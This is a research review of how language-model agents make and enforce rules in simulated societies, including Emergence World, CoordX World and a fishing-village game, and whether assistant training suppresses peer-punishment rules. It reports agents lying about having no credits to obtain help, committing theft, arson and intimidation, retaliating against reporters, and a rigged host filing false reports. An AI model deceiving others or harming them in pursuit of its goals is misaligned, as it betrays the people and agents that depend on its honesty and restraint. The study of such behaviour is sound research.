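When the town hall passed a proposal, a background program could amend the constitution, change the simulation's settings, or create or remove an agent. Nothing in the thirty runs had this power. But passing a new article in the town hall did not enforce it, and Akkil and colleagues treat compliance as a separate question, which their count of articles doesn't measure.

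The towns developed very differently:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The crime figures come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment. For the mixed town, the paper's counts for individual agents add up to only 237. Grok's agents all died within about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents died within seven, mainly because they neglected their own survival. Each row describes one run, but repeated runs showed the same broad pattern.

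Towns with more laws did not reliably have less crime. Crime kept rising in Gemini's town while it added 12 articles, and GPT-5-mini's agents passed no laws and committed almost no crimes.

### Fifty-eight proposals and almost no dissent

The agents in Claude's town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor, even though they had been instructed to weigh the pros and cons and not to support everything. Akkil and colleagues classify any approval rate above 85% as a rubber stamp.

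The voting procedure probably inflated the figure. The proposer counted as a supporter, and a proposal passed automatically once six of the other nine agents had voted for it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting usually seems to have stopped at about six. Up to three agents could have objected to a proposal without ever voting on it.

The high approval rate makes this town useful for studying what agents propose, which the final rule sets from the thirty runs can't show. If Claude's agents approved nearly every proposal, their laws are an almost complete record of what they proposed.

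On the first day, the town passed a proposal called "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". Judging by its title, the proposal combines an administrative penalty with redistribution, two of the most common devices in the thirty codes. The town also required public research claims to be testable, gave its members trust scores and later added rules on accountability for wagers. A trust score can work as a sanction if agents refuse to deal with low-scoring members. None of the published titles suggests that members should give up something of their own to punish an offender.

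Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had a role description telling it to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and to make inaction expensive. The agents that voted for the tax had other roles, but they had all inherited a constitution under which stagnation is a breach of the social contract. So the episode shows that Claude was willing to write and adopt a penalty, but not that it would have thought of one unprompted.

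The paper gives the titles and subjects of these laws but not their penalty clauses. Akkil and colleagues have released the logs of proposals and votes, so other researchers could sort all 58 proposals into the categories that Niranjani and colleagues used. Those researchers could also check how large the penalties were, who was supposed to collect them and whether any proposal included punishment by members.

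The town's laws did not prevent every kind of free riding. Some agents who still had credits told others that they had none left and would shut down without help. An audit of the town's accounts confirmed 18 such lies, more than in any other town, counting a lie told to five agents as five. The first statements flagged as deceptive date from the tenth day, long after the town had started passing laws.

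### Retaliation outside the law

Most of the ways agents in Emergence World could directly hurt an offender were crimes. A law requiring members to punch free riders, for example, would have contradicted the rules the agents started with. Agents could legally withhold gifts of credits or votes for a grant, but they would lose nothing by doing so. Peer punishment may therefore be absent from the published titles more because of how the town was designed than because of what the models preferred.

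Some agents retaliated anyway. On the first day in Grok's town, Flora threatened Anchor, the conflict mediator, saying "tax evaders pay first", and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Anchor demanded double the amount back and threatened to put a bounty on Flora. If Anchor had funded the bounty itself, this would have been close to peer punishment, because Anchor would have paid to have Flora hurt. But Grok's town never added an article to its constitution, so such bounties never became part of it.

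A Claude agent called Kade also retaliated in the mixed town. Flora, which ran on Gemini there, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other offences in 4,122 actions. In the town where every agent ran on Claude, the agent with the same role committed no offences in 1,826 actions.

Akkil and colleagues interpret Kade's behavior as a sign that agents pick up the norms of those around them. A simpler explanation is that nobody in the all-Claude town had burned down Kade's home. Either way, a lack of offenders can make a model look more reluctant to retaliate than it is, as happened with some models in the public goods games. But theft benefits the thief, so Kade's response was not punishment that left it worse off.

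### A vote to remove an agent

The clearest case of exclusion happened in the mixed town. Emergence AI reports that Mira, an agent running on Gemini, cast the decisive vote for its own removal after the town's government and Mira's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, Mira also voted to remove its partner, after both had committed arson. ThePrint, quoting The Guardian, adds that other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" because the pair's behavior worried them.

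The researchers had built in the power to remove agents by vote, but the agents wrote the act themselves and decided whom to use it against. They chose their targets well, since Mira and its partner Flora committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown.

In the public goods experiment in which students could expel one another, half of the members had to agree to an expulsion. The agents needed 70%, and they reached it only because Mira voted for its own expulsion. So the case shows that a group of agents can draft and use an expulsion law, but not that the group could have removed an offender that wanted to stay.

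Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, or that the behavior had run its course. A more direct explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died by the end. Two agents had committed nine tenths of the crimes, so losing even one of them would have reduced crime considerably.

### What happened when researchers added penalties

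Emergence World had no official way to punish a crime except the agents' own votes. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town with enforcement in November 2026 and reported the results in *Guardrails Between Agents*. Their version, CoordX World, had ten agents running on a newer Grok model, with the same roles and constitution but only 39 possible actions. The researchers designed the penalties themselves, so the experiment tests how agents behave under sanctions rather than whether they would write them.

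A victim or witness could report a crime. If the report was proven, the offender immediately lost Influence, a score that affected how much it earned from work. In one condition, proof depended on witnesses and often failed. In the other, the system kept a signed record of every action, which could prove any accurate report. These are the total crimes in five runs of three simulated days each:

| Condition | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
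|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Penalties, proof from witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Penalties, proof from the record | 251 | 9 |

Penalties did not restrain Anchor, whose role description told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there were penalties, and fewest when proof was certain, but there were so few crimes that chance could explain the pattern. The prompts also told agents how likely a report was to succeed, so this warning may have had an effect even if the penalties did not.

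Agents rarely reported crimes in these runs, because they had to walk to the police station first. In a second set of runs, they could report from anywhere and reported about a third of all crimes. Offenders still committed another crime after 49 of the 57 penalties. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend.

The paper attributes Anchor's persistence to its prompt, but the incentives would have produced the same behavior. The researchers' rough calculation puts the gain from intimidating somebody at 80 Influence points and the loss after a proven report at 210. The expected loss is therefore:

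expected loss = 210 × chance of a report × chance of proof

With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss from a crime was about 69 points when the record guaranteed proof and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. The gain was larger in both cases. The expected loss would have exceeded the gain only if agents had reported more than 38% of intimidations when proof was certain, or more than 78% when it depended on witnesses. So the result doesn't show that agents ignore penalties that outweigh the gain.

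Offenders also took revenge on the agents that reported them. In the first set of runs, they committed 28 crimes against these agents when proof came from witnesses and 33 when it came from the record, though one run accounted for 25 of the 33. In the second set, the figures were 15 and 17.

An administrative penalty is supposed to spare members the burden of punishing offenders. Here the authority charged members nothing to apply the penalty, but somebody first had to report the crime and risk revenge. That brings back second-order free riding, because members can leave the reporting, rather than the punishing, to others. The penalties in the thirty deliberated codes would have faced a similar problem wherever an authority had to rely on members for information.

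### A dishonest authority that nobody tried to expel

In another part of the same study, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organizations. One organization ran the platform and judged every report. In some runs, its program cheated by letting the organization's own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against the other organizations' agents. The cheating was written into the program, so none of the agents chose it.

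In five runs with a cheating host, Anchor, which belonged to the host's organization, committed all 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints. It also filed 55 false reports and upheld all of them, and each one led to a penalty for an innocent agent.

Agents of the two honest organizations kept using the institution that had failed them, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They did not retaliate more than they had under an honest host. Nobody proposed removing any member of the cheating organization, including Anchor, even though the town's rules allowed it. Anchor had committed 39 of its crimes against agents of its own organization.

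This looks like a strong reluctance to exclude anyone, but these runs lasted only two simulated days, compared with 15 days for the mixed town in Emergence World. According to the paper, votes to remove an offender had little time to develop.

The study has other limits. All its agents used one Grok model, which the researchers chose as the hardest case because they considered Grok's town the most violent in Emergence World. One agent with a prompt that encouraged conflict committed most of the crimes. But the prompt can't be the only cause, because an agent with the same role committed no crimes in the all-Claude town and only three in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol under test, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces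 the risk of selective reporting.

### A fishing village that votes on its policy

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let agents both punish each other and make rules. Ten agents fish in a shared lake. Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, may punish another agent, proposes a policy for the group and votes on the proposals. The fish grow back, but more slowly if the agents have taken too many. A run ends when the lake is exhausted or an agent starves.

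An agent's balance changes each round as follows:

new balance = old balance + catch − food − γ (if it punished somebody) − β (if somebody punished it)

The researchers built this sanction into the game. In the prompt for the punishment stage, agents read that they can reduce a violator's payoff and will lose some of their own by doing so. However, the published list of settings has the violator's loss (β) as 10 and the punisher's loss (γ) as 0. If the runs with language models used those values, punishers lost nothing, and the sanction would not count as peer punishment as defined for the thirty runs.

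In a simpler version with programmed agents, the community's fishing limit was the median of the numbers everyone had proposed. Switching off punishment after 15 rounds made cooperation collapse sooner. The language models instead wrote their policies in ordinary sentences. The paper does not report how often they punished anyone, and they were never run without punishment, so it can't show how punishment affected them.

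The published example policies differ between models. GPT-4o's policies encouraged villagers to limit their fishing, and none of the six examples mentions a penalty. DeepSeek-R1's policies began similarly, but by round 40 they required villagers to contribute to a common pool. The example from round 50 calls for a "strict effort range of 0.6-0.65 with penalties" but doesn't specify who should impose them.

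Where fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1's villages often survived until the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o's usually lasted about 30 rounds. The penalties can't explain this difference, since they appear only in the last example, when the village had already survived. The examples come from one village per model, so another village with the same model might have written something different.

The form for proposing a policy, like the one in the thirty runs, doesn't mention punishment. Agents use it to propose what others in the community should do, but only the prompt for the punishment stage says that villagers can punish one another. The published policies don't instruct villagers to punish.

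*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had language models propose rules in response to descriptions of legal cases, justify them and vote on one another's proposals. It examined trust and reciprocity in the votes, and the arguments agents used to win support. The results concern how models build a majority, so they are of little help in judging whether models avoid sanctions.

### How far the thirty-run result extends

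These projects make it less likely that GPT-OSS-120B is unusual in accepting impersonal penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a tax on inactivity, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote penalties into a fishing policy. GPT-4o's examples show that a model can make rules for a long time without attaching any sanction to them, so penalties may be less common in some models' rules than in the thirty codes, where they were nearly universal.

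Whether agents expel a member seems to depend heavily on circumstances. The mixed town voted to remove an arsonist, while the agents in CoordX World did not propose removing an agent that had committed dozens of crimes. The two worlds differed in their models, length and available actions, so these results don't show which models are more willing to expel a member.

The evidence on peer punishment from other models is consistent with the thirty runs but adds little to them. No published title or policy requires members to punish others at a loss to themselves. But the form used in the fishing village had no option to punish, and Emergence World treated most ways of hurting another agent as crimes. Either condition could keep peer punishment out of the laws, whichever model wrote them.

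The number of independent groups is also small, since only three of the five towns in Emergence World added anything to their constitution. Even if a search of their logs found no duty to punish, the formula used for the thirty runs would give an upper limit of 63% for the share of such towns that might adopt one.

Models also differ in whether they make laws at all when they aren't required to. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted on any proposals. In Emergence World, agents had to go to the town hall to propose or vote, whereas the program in the thirty runs gave every agent a form at fixed times. GPT-5-mini might have written laws much like GPT-OSS-120B's if it had received the same form. Running the original public goods game with Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and changing nothing else, would be a better test of whether the result generalizes than any comparison between these worlds.

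## Is assistant training the cause?

All the models whose rules have appeared so far had gone through assistant training. Testing more assistants would show how often they leave out peer punishment, but not whether the training causes the omission. To find that out, researchers would have to compare an assistant with the base model it was trained from.

Four projects have compared base models with assistants on social or moral decisions. None tested rule-writing or compared how often the two punish, so they can only show whether assistant training changes social behavior in ways that might also affect rule-writing.

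### Predicting what people will do

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models predict people's behavior. The researchers collected transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants. They gave models each transcript up to the point where the participant answered, then measured the probability the models assigned to the answer the participant gave.

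Base models beat the assistants built on them in almost every pairing, but by small margins. Instruction-tuned models were worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average and reasoning models by 0.14, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

The collection includes the public goods experiment with 360 conditions, in which half of the groups could punish. Binz and colleagues report results only for whole fields, such as economic games, so the figures for punishment are unknown. If the transcripts include the punishment stage, other researchers could use the available data to check whether assistants underestimate how often people punish. This would be an easy first test of whether assistant training changes a model's predictions about punishment.

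Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran a similar test on strategic games. They took 120 pairs, each a base model and its assistant version, and had them predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. The model whose predictions correlated more closely with the real decisions won the comparison. The researchers also tested one-off games and choices between lotteries:

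| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, all four kinds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-off two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The assistants did better when players had no history with each other and worse once they had one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts predictions towards behavior that people approve of and away from things that people do but may not endorse, such as bluffing and retaliation.

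Punishing a free rider is a kind of retaliation, so the same shift could make an assistant less likely to propose it. But none of the games had a punishment stage, and predicting what a person will do is different from deciding what a group should do. Favoring approved behavior distorts a forecast, but it is not obviously a fault in a rule, since rules are meant to set out how members should behave.

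The assistants' predictions for one-off games were also closer to game theory's solution for selfish players, in which nobody punishes a free rider because the punisher bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. An assistant could therefore leave out peer punishment because it predicts that members won't carry it out, rather than to avoid harm.

### How a mild dislike could remove a rule

Training from human ratings doesn't have to forbid a kind of text to make it rare. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of such training, which in words is:

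probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(*r* / *β*)

Here *r* is the text's reward, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. The probability of a text changes exponentially with *r*, so training makes text that raters like more common and text they dislike rarer.

Suppose a base model would order peer punishment in 5% of its proposals, and raters score those proposals 2*β* lower than the rest. (Nobody has measured either number.) Training would divide the odds of such a proposal by e², or about 7.4, so it would appear in only 0.7% of proposals. The chance of seeing at least one in a run of 30 proposals would fall from 79% to 19%, and the chance of seeing none in ten runs would rise from practically zero to 12%.

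So even a mild dislike among raters could produce a record close to that of the ten public goods runs. The formula never reduces a probability to zero, however, so a large enough sample of proposals should still contain a few punishment rules. The same record would also arise without any training effect if the base model hardly ever proposed peer punishment. Distinguishing these cases requires counting a base model's own proposals.

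### Bigger contributions and a preference for inaction

Assistant training seems to make models more generous. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game without punishment. The instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round, and instruction tuning affected first-round contributions more than any other setting, including model size and the framing of the game. The instruction-tuned models also contributed somewhat more in the second half.

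Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The instruction-tuned models were asked to choose an amount, while the base models completed a sentence that stopped just before the number. The paper tested only instruction-tuned models in the punishment stage, so the results can't show whether training changed how much the models punished.

Of the thirty deliberated codes, 27 set a minimum contribution and 29 included a penalty. This doesn't fit the idea that a generous model might see little need for sanctions because it expects everyone to contribute.

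The most direct evidence that assistant training changes moral choices comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave four assistants and a sample of Americans 22 dilemmas, some about moral rules and others about sacrificing one's own interest for a group. According to the abstract, the assistants were more altruistic than people and had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, but only about half the time when it required action.

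Researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version had a strong omission bias, while the base version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training. Further training a base model doesn't always produce the bias, so the content of that training seems to be what matters.

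Omission bias could affect how a model writes rules. Ordering members to take a free rider's tokens endorses a harmful act, while leaving the order out only lets free riding continue. *Do No Harm* reports a related pattern in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which are less likely than people to accept harming one person to help many. It suggests that safety training is the likely reason, but comparing the models with people can't separate the effect of that training from that of the base model's training text.

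Omission bias should also have made the thirty groups reluctant to write fines and threats of elimination, but they wrote them almost every time. If the bias played a part, it must have applied to harm that one member does to another and not to harm done by an authority.

Cheung and colleagues found a second bias in most of the assistants, a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded. If agents showed this bias when voting on new rules, they would reject many of them. Not all newer models have it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas and separated three things that a yes-or-no question mixes together: the word "yes" or "no", its place in the list of options, and the judgment it expresses.

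Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias towards "no", −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that bias came entirely from the word and its position. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but it leaned towards approval by 0.42 when Huang balanced the words and positions. An agent's vote may depend partly on how the ballot is laid out. The voting prompt listed approval first in all thirty runs.

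### What developers' principles cover

Written principles for models go back to Constitutional AI, a training method that Bai and others introduced in 2022 (*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*). Niranjani and colleagues point out that the method applies fixed, human-written principles to a single model. Its designers did not address agents that write rules for each other.

OpenAI's current principles include harm minimization, although the company's firm limits mostly concern matters far more serious than tokens in a game. This principle might still lead a model to choose the least harmful sanction that works. A fine and a peer punishment of the same size hurt the offender equally, but peer punishment also hurts the punisher. A model that followed the principle carefully would therefore have good reason to prefer the fine, at least where somebody can collect it.

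OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-120B to follow an order of priority when instructions conflict. That order doesn't cover who should punish whom in a group, but the model may have generalized from it to a broader deference to authority, and so left enforcement to the overseer, the most powerful figure in its prompt. This is a guess, and the published results neither support it nor rule it out.

Fairness is harder to trace to a written principle. Shapira and colleagues describe preference training as favoring answers that raters find cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. These qualities can conflict in a public goods game. Free riding is unfair, which is a reason to act against it, but doing so might set colleagues against each other, which could seem socially inappropriate.

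Nothing in these principles discourages a model from proposing penalties. If assistant training did discourage peer punishment, it probably did so through raters' preferences or examples of helpful answers.

### Avoiding harm and avoiding disagreement

GPT-OSS-120B wrote penalties into nearly every code when it was a member of the group, and it ordered members to punish each other when it was an outside designer. This does not fit the simplest explanation based on assistant training, which is that the model avoids harm and so would leave out every kind of sanction in both roles. Most other assistants also pay to punish when researchers show them an offender, and all four models that Liu and colleagues tested punished unfair splits more often than people did.

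The model may accept a penalty from an authority but avoid telling one member to hurt another. This narrower version fits the codes better and would also explain the mentors and the halved penalty, but not the outside designer's order. The reluctance would have to disappear when the model designs rules for others, or when a prompt lists punishment among the available actions.

Agreeableness is a different trait, and it could affect either what the models propose or how they vote. Agreeable voters approve what their colleagues propose, so they would have passed a punishment rule if someone had proposed one. Claude's town in Emergence World, where 98% of votes were in favor, is an example of such voting. If the thirty groups voted the same way, the lack of a punishment rule suggests that hardly anyone proposed one, rather than that voters rejected it.

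Agreeableness could also stop agents from making proposals that others might dislike. If it did, they would probably avoid any rule that singles people out, but the trading group adopted warnings, a cut in an offender's share and a threat of elimination. Niranjani and colleagues have not published vote counts, so nobody can yet say how often members of the thirty groups disagreed.

### Office language and an incomplete form

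The deliberated codes read like documents from a large organization. Besides the improvement plans, they contain suspension criteria, review cycles and caps on bonuses. The gridworld code requires agents to log joint tasks and name everyone involved, and the trading code requires an "actionable trade insight" in the group chat each round. Niranjani and colleagues note that these rules are five to ten times as long as the evolved ones.

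If the model was imitating workplace policies, that would explain the lack of peer punishment, since few staff handbooks tell employees to pay to punish one another. Unlike the other accounts, imitation also explains why the codes refer to contribution units and communal shares that didn't exist in the games. A model working out what would help its own group would be less likely to invent them.

The habit could come from pretraining or from assistant training. Pretraining data includes many handbooks and by-laws, and assistant training includes a lot of practice at writing business documents. Imitation is therefore an alternative to the assistant-training hypothesis only if base models show the habit too.

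The habit also depends on the prompt, because the same model wrote short commands when it designed the rules from outside the group. The deliberation prompts described the task as a constitutional deliberation, the rules as a constitution and the proposals as amendments, wording that encourages formal clauses. The search prompt asked for behavioral instructions and showed the model how the players' actions worked.

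The form that the agents filled in also left out the punish action. If that is why they didn't propose peer punishment, adding one sentence that mentions the action should change the result. The outside designer's rule fits this explanation, since the designer's prompt described the action and what an agent gives up to use it. But when Claude 4.5 Opus designed rules for the gridworld, it had attack and theft in its list of actions and still wrote no sanctions, so mentioning an action may make a rule about it possible without making one likely.

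The agents may not have depended on the form alone. They had read about the punish action during the game, and Niranjani and colleagues list a memory of 25 messages among the agents' settings. If that memory was available while they wrote proposals, an agent that could see its own recent punishments would have needed no reminder of the action.

### Members who would have to pay

Niranjani and colleagues attribute the missing peer-punishment rule to the rule writer's membership in the group. If they are right, an outsider should propose peer punishment even when given the members' form and no list of actions, and members should avoid it even when they would lose nothing by it. No published run tests either prediction. An experiment by Ertan and colleagues counts against the idea that group members generally avoid peer punishment, because nearly all of its student groups ended up allowing members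 to punish low contributors. But those groups didn't oblige anyone to punish, so members may still be reluctant to create such a duty.

Agents may also have avoided punishment rules because each token a player spent on punishment moved it closer to being the poorest and so to elimination. Agents still punished each other freely during play, but probably not the same players that a rule would have targeted. A player who wants to survive should attack somebody almost as poor as itself, who can take its place at the bottom. A rule against free riders directs punishment at the richest players, who are in the least danger of elimination. Selfish agents could therefore punish often and still not want a rule that told them whom to punish.

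If this explanation is right, peer punishment should appear in the rules when punishers lose nothing by punishing or when there is no overseer. It explains less well why the rules would leave out a duty to punish that everyone shares, because each punisher would lose the same amount and nobody would fall behind the others. The agents might not have worked that out.

### A sensible preference for an authority

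The agents may simply have made a good choice. People also prefer penalties from an authority when these are free, and an agent that expected the overseer to apply the rules had no need for peer punishment.

A sensible preference would depend on whether the authority works, so agents who learn that nobody collects the fines should drop them or find another way to enforce the rules. The three printed codes still relied on an authority after four or eight deliberations, although no authority had collected a fine in that time. This is only weak evidence that the preference is habit rather than judgment, because the agents may never have realized that the fines went uncollected.

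Of these explanations, the wording of the form and the imitation of policy documents account for the most with the fewest assumptions. Neither requires the model to have any attitude to punishment. Assistant training may have strengthened both by making the model follow its prompt closely and write in an official style, but that is very different from teaching it to avoid harm.

### An experiment that could separate them

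The missing experiment would change one thing at a time and include a base model. GPT-OSS-120B is unsuitable because OpenAI released it only as a finished assistant. Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 all have base versions, and Binz and colleagues describe Olmo as fully open and reproducible. The researchers would first repeat the original public goods deliberation with the assistant version of the chosen model. If it proposed peer punishment, it would lack the behavior the experiment is meant to explain, and they would need to choose another model.

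The main experiment would vary four things:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | Base version | Assistant version |
| Position | Member of the group | Outside designer |
| Punish action | The prompt gives the action and its price | The drafting prompt leaves it out |
| Central enforcement | A program collects every fine | Nobody collects fines, and the drafter knows it |

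These make 16 combinations. With 20 groups in each, the experiment needs 320 runs, less than twice the number Niranjani and colleagues carried out. Each factor splits the runs into halves of 160. If 5% of groups in one half proposed peer punishment and 15% in the other, the experiment would detect a statistically significant difference more than 80% of the time. Comparisons that use fewer runs need larger differences. For example, when the members' prompt leaves out the punish action, there would be 40 groups with each version of the model. A difference of 8 groups proposing peer punishment with one version and none with the other would arise by chance only about once in 190 times.

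Members and outside designers also need the same information about the game, and the outside designers should get no more chances to revise than the members do. One assistant model should play all the games, so that only the drafters differ. The overseer should be absent, because its eliminations change both the cost of punishment and the membership of the group.

Writing the prompts is the hardest part, because a base model continues a text instead of following instructions. Shapira and colleagues found that base models gave usable answers when the prompt ended with a partly completed record. With looser wording, the share of probability on valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. The proposal form could likewise be written as meeting minutes that stop where the text of a new rule should begin. The base and assistant versions would both complete the same minutes, and the assistant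 would also do the task in its usual chat format, to show how much the format matters. The minutes would have to leave out sample rules, because a base model would copy them.

Even then, being a member of the group would mean something different for the assistant and the base model. The assistant answers as the member that the prompt tells it to be, while the base model writes what a member in such a document would probably propose. The base model is therefore a good measure of what the training text contains, but a poor test of self-interest.

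Raters who don't know which condition a proposal came from should sort every proposal, whether or not the group adopted it, into separate categories for rules that require members to punish, rules that allow or limit punishment, and rules that forbid it. The analysis should treat each group as one data point, since proposals from the same group influence one another.

Two additions would test the remaining explanations. The researchers could repeat the member conditions with the overseer present, once with the usual fee for punishing and once with no fee. They could also have every group vote on a finished punishment rule, with a "yes" adopting the rule in half of the groups and rejecting it in the other half. Agents that simply tend to say yes would do so in both halves.

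### Which result would support which explanation

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The base version proposes peer punishment more often than the assistant, in both positions and from the same minutes | Assistant training |
| The assistant catches up once the prompt gives the punish action | Training affects which ideas come up, not which ones the model accepts |
| Both versions propose it when the prompt gives the action and rarely otherwise | Prompt wording |
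| Both versions write fines even when they know that nobody will collect them | Imitation of policy documents |
| The assistant proposes it as an outsider but not as a member, even when punishing is free | Membership |
| Members propose it when punishing is free or the overseer is absent | The punisher's own cost |
| It appears mainly when nobody collects fines | A sensible preference for central penalties |
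| Agents approve the finished rule and also approve keeping it out | Agreeable voting |

Some of these results could occur together. For instance, the assistant might propose peer punishment less often than the base version in every condition, while the prompt's wording affected both versions much more. Training would then be a minor cause, and a designer could compensate for it by describing the punish action to the drafter.

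A difference between the two versions would also not show which part of training caused it. Harm avoidance should appear mainly when developers start to reward answers that raters prefer or that follow safety rules. A habit of office-style writing could appear earlier, when the model first learns from examples of good answers. Because Olmo's training is reproducible, researchers could test the model after each stage to see when punishment rules become rarer.

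## AI as a designer of rules for people

The thirty deliberated codes applied only to copies of the model that wrote them. The stakes are higher when a housing cooperative or a licensing office asks an assistant to draft rules, because people will pay the fines, or lose the shared benefit if nobody can collect fines.

The deliberating agents readily wrote penalties. If assistants were reluctant to write enforceable sanctions, the people who keep the rules would suffer most. A cleaning rota without consequences, for example, lasts only as long as the residents who clean will put up with those who don't. However, the agents did not provide for anyone able to apply the penalties. Among people, this omission is often harmless because a committee or court can enforce the rules, but it matters more in a new group with no such body. In a group that mixes people with software agents, a fine may also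 have no effect on an agent with no money of its own, so it has to reach whoever runs the agent and can change its instructions.

### A designer trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, built a neural network that only decided how to divide a pot of money. It had no assistant training and wrote no text. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to put in the pot, which then grew by 60%. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

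The researchers trained the designer in four steps:

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game.
2. They trained other neural networks to imitate these players, by predicting what each would contribute next.
3. They let the designer divide the pot among the imitation players, and rewarded it for winning their votes against a rival scheme.
4. They tested the result on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

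In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they had received. The imitation players therefore voted by this formula:

chance of voting for scheme A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*a* − *b*)))

Here *a* and *b* are a player's payouts under schemes A and B, each divided by the player's coins per round and added up over the game. A player who got one round's worth of coins more from A than from B would vote for A about 80% of the time.

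### How it treated free riders

The designer competed against three schemes the researchers took from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian scheme divides the pot equally. The libertarian scheme gives each player back 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 4 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

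Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and the others have 4 each, which they contribute in full. The players then finish the round with these amounts:

| Scheme | Richest player, giving everything | Richest player, giving nothing | Each other player, if the richest gives everything | Each other player, if the richest gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
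| Libertarian | 16 | 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

The liberal egalitarian scheme rewards the poorer players for contributing but gives the richest player a reason to contribute less. In the experiment, the richest player did so when the others had less.

The trained designer's scheme was similar but harsher on free riders. It paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. This is an administrative penalty, and unlike the ones in the thirty codes, it worked, because the program that set it also controlled the money.

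The designer was rewarded only for popularity, and it learned to penalize free riders. But it could only divide the pot, not propose peer punishment, so the result can't show whether a model without assistant training would write a rule for it.

### How people voted

New groups played ten rounds under the trained scheme and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The trained scheme won a majority against every rival:

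| Rival scheme | Votes for the trained scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Scheme trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

Its lead over the liberal egalitarian scheme disappeared in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4% of the votes, close enough to half that the difference could be chance.

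The scheme trained on selfish players was developed with the same method, except that its simulated players maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. A rule-writer that misjudges how people will respond can therefore harm even the majority it favors.

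The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the program to give the richest player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. So people, who have had no assistant training, also held back from sanctions when they designed a scheme, and this may have lost them votes.

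Koster and colleagues warn that a designer trained to win majorities may sacrifice minorities, and they say their results do not support government by AI. The players didn't know whether a person or a program was dividing the pot, and they might have voted differently if they had. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by several of the same researchers, adds that people who know their choices will train a designer could act strategically to influence it. Votes also leave out deliberation, which is a large part of democracy. The review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and reports that researchers do not consider such schemes ready for real use.

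### Short exclusions and a rule people could read

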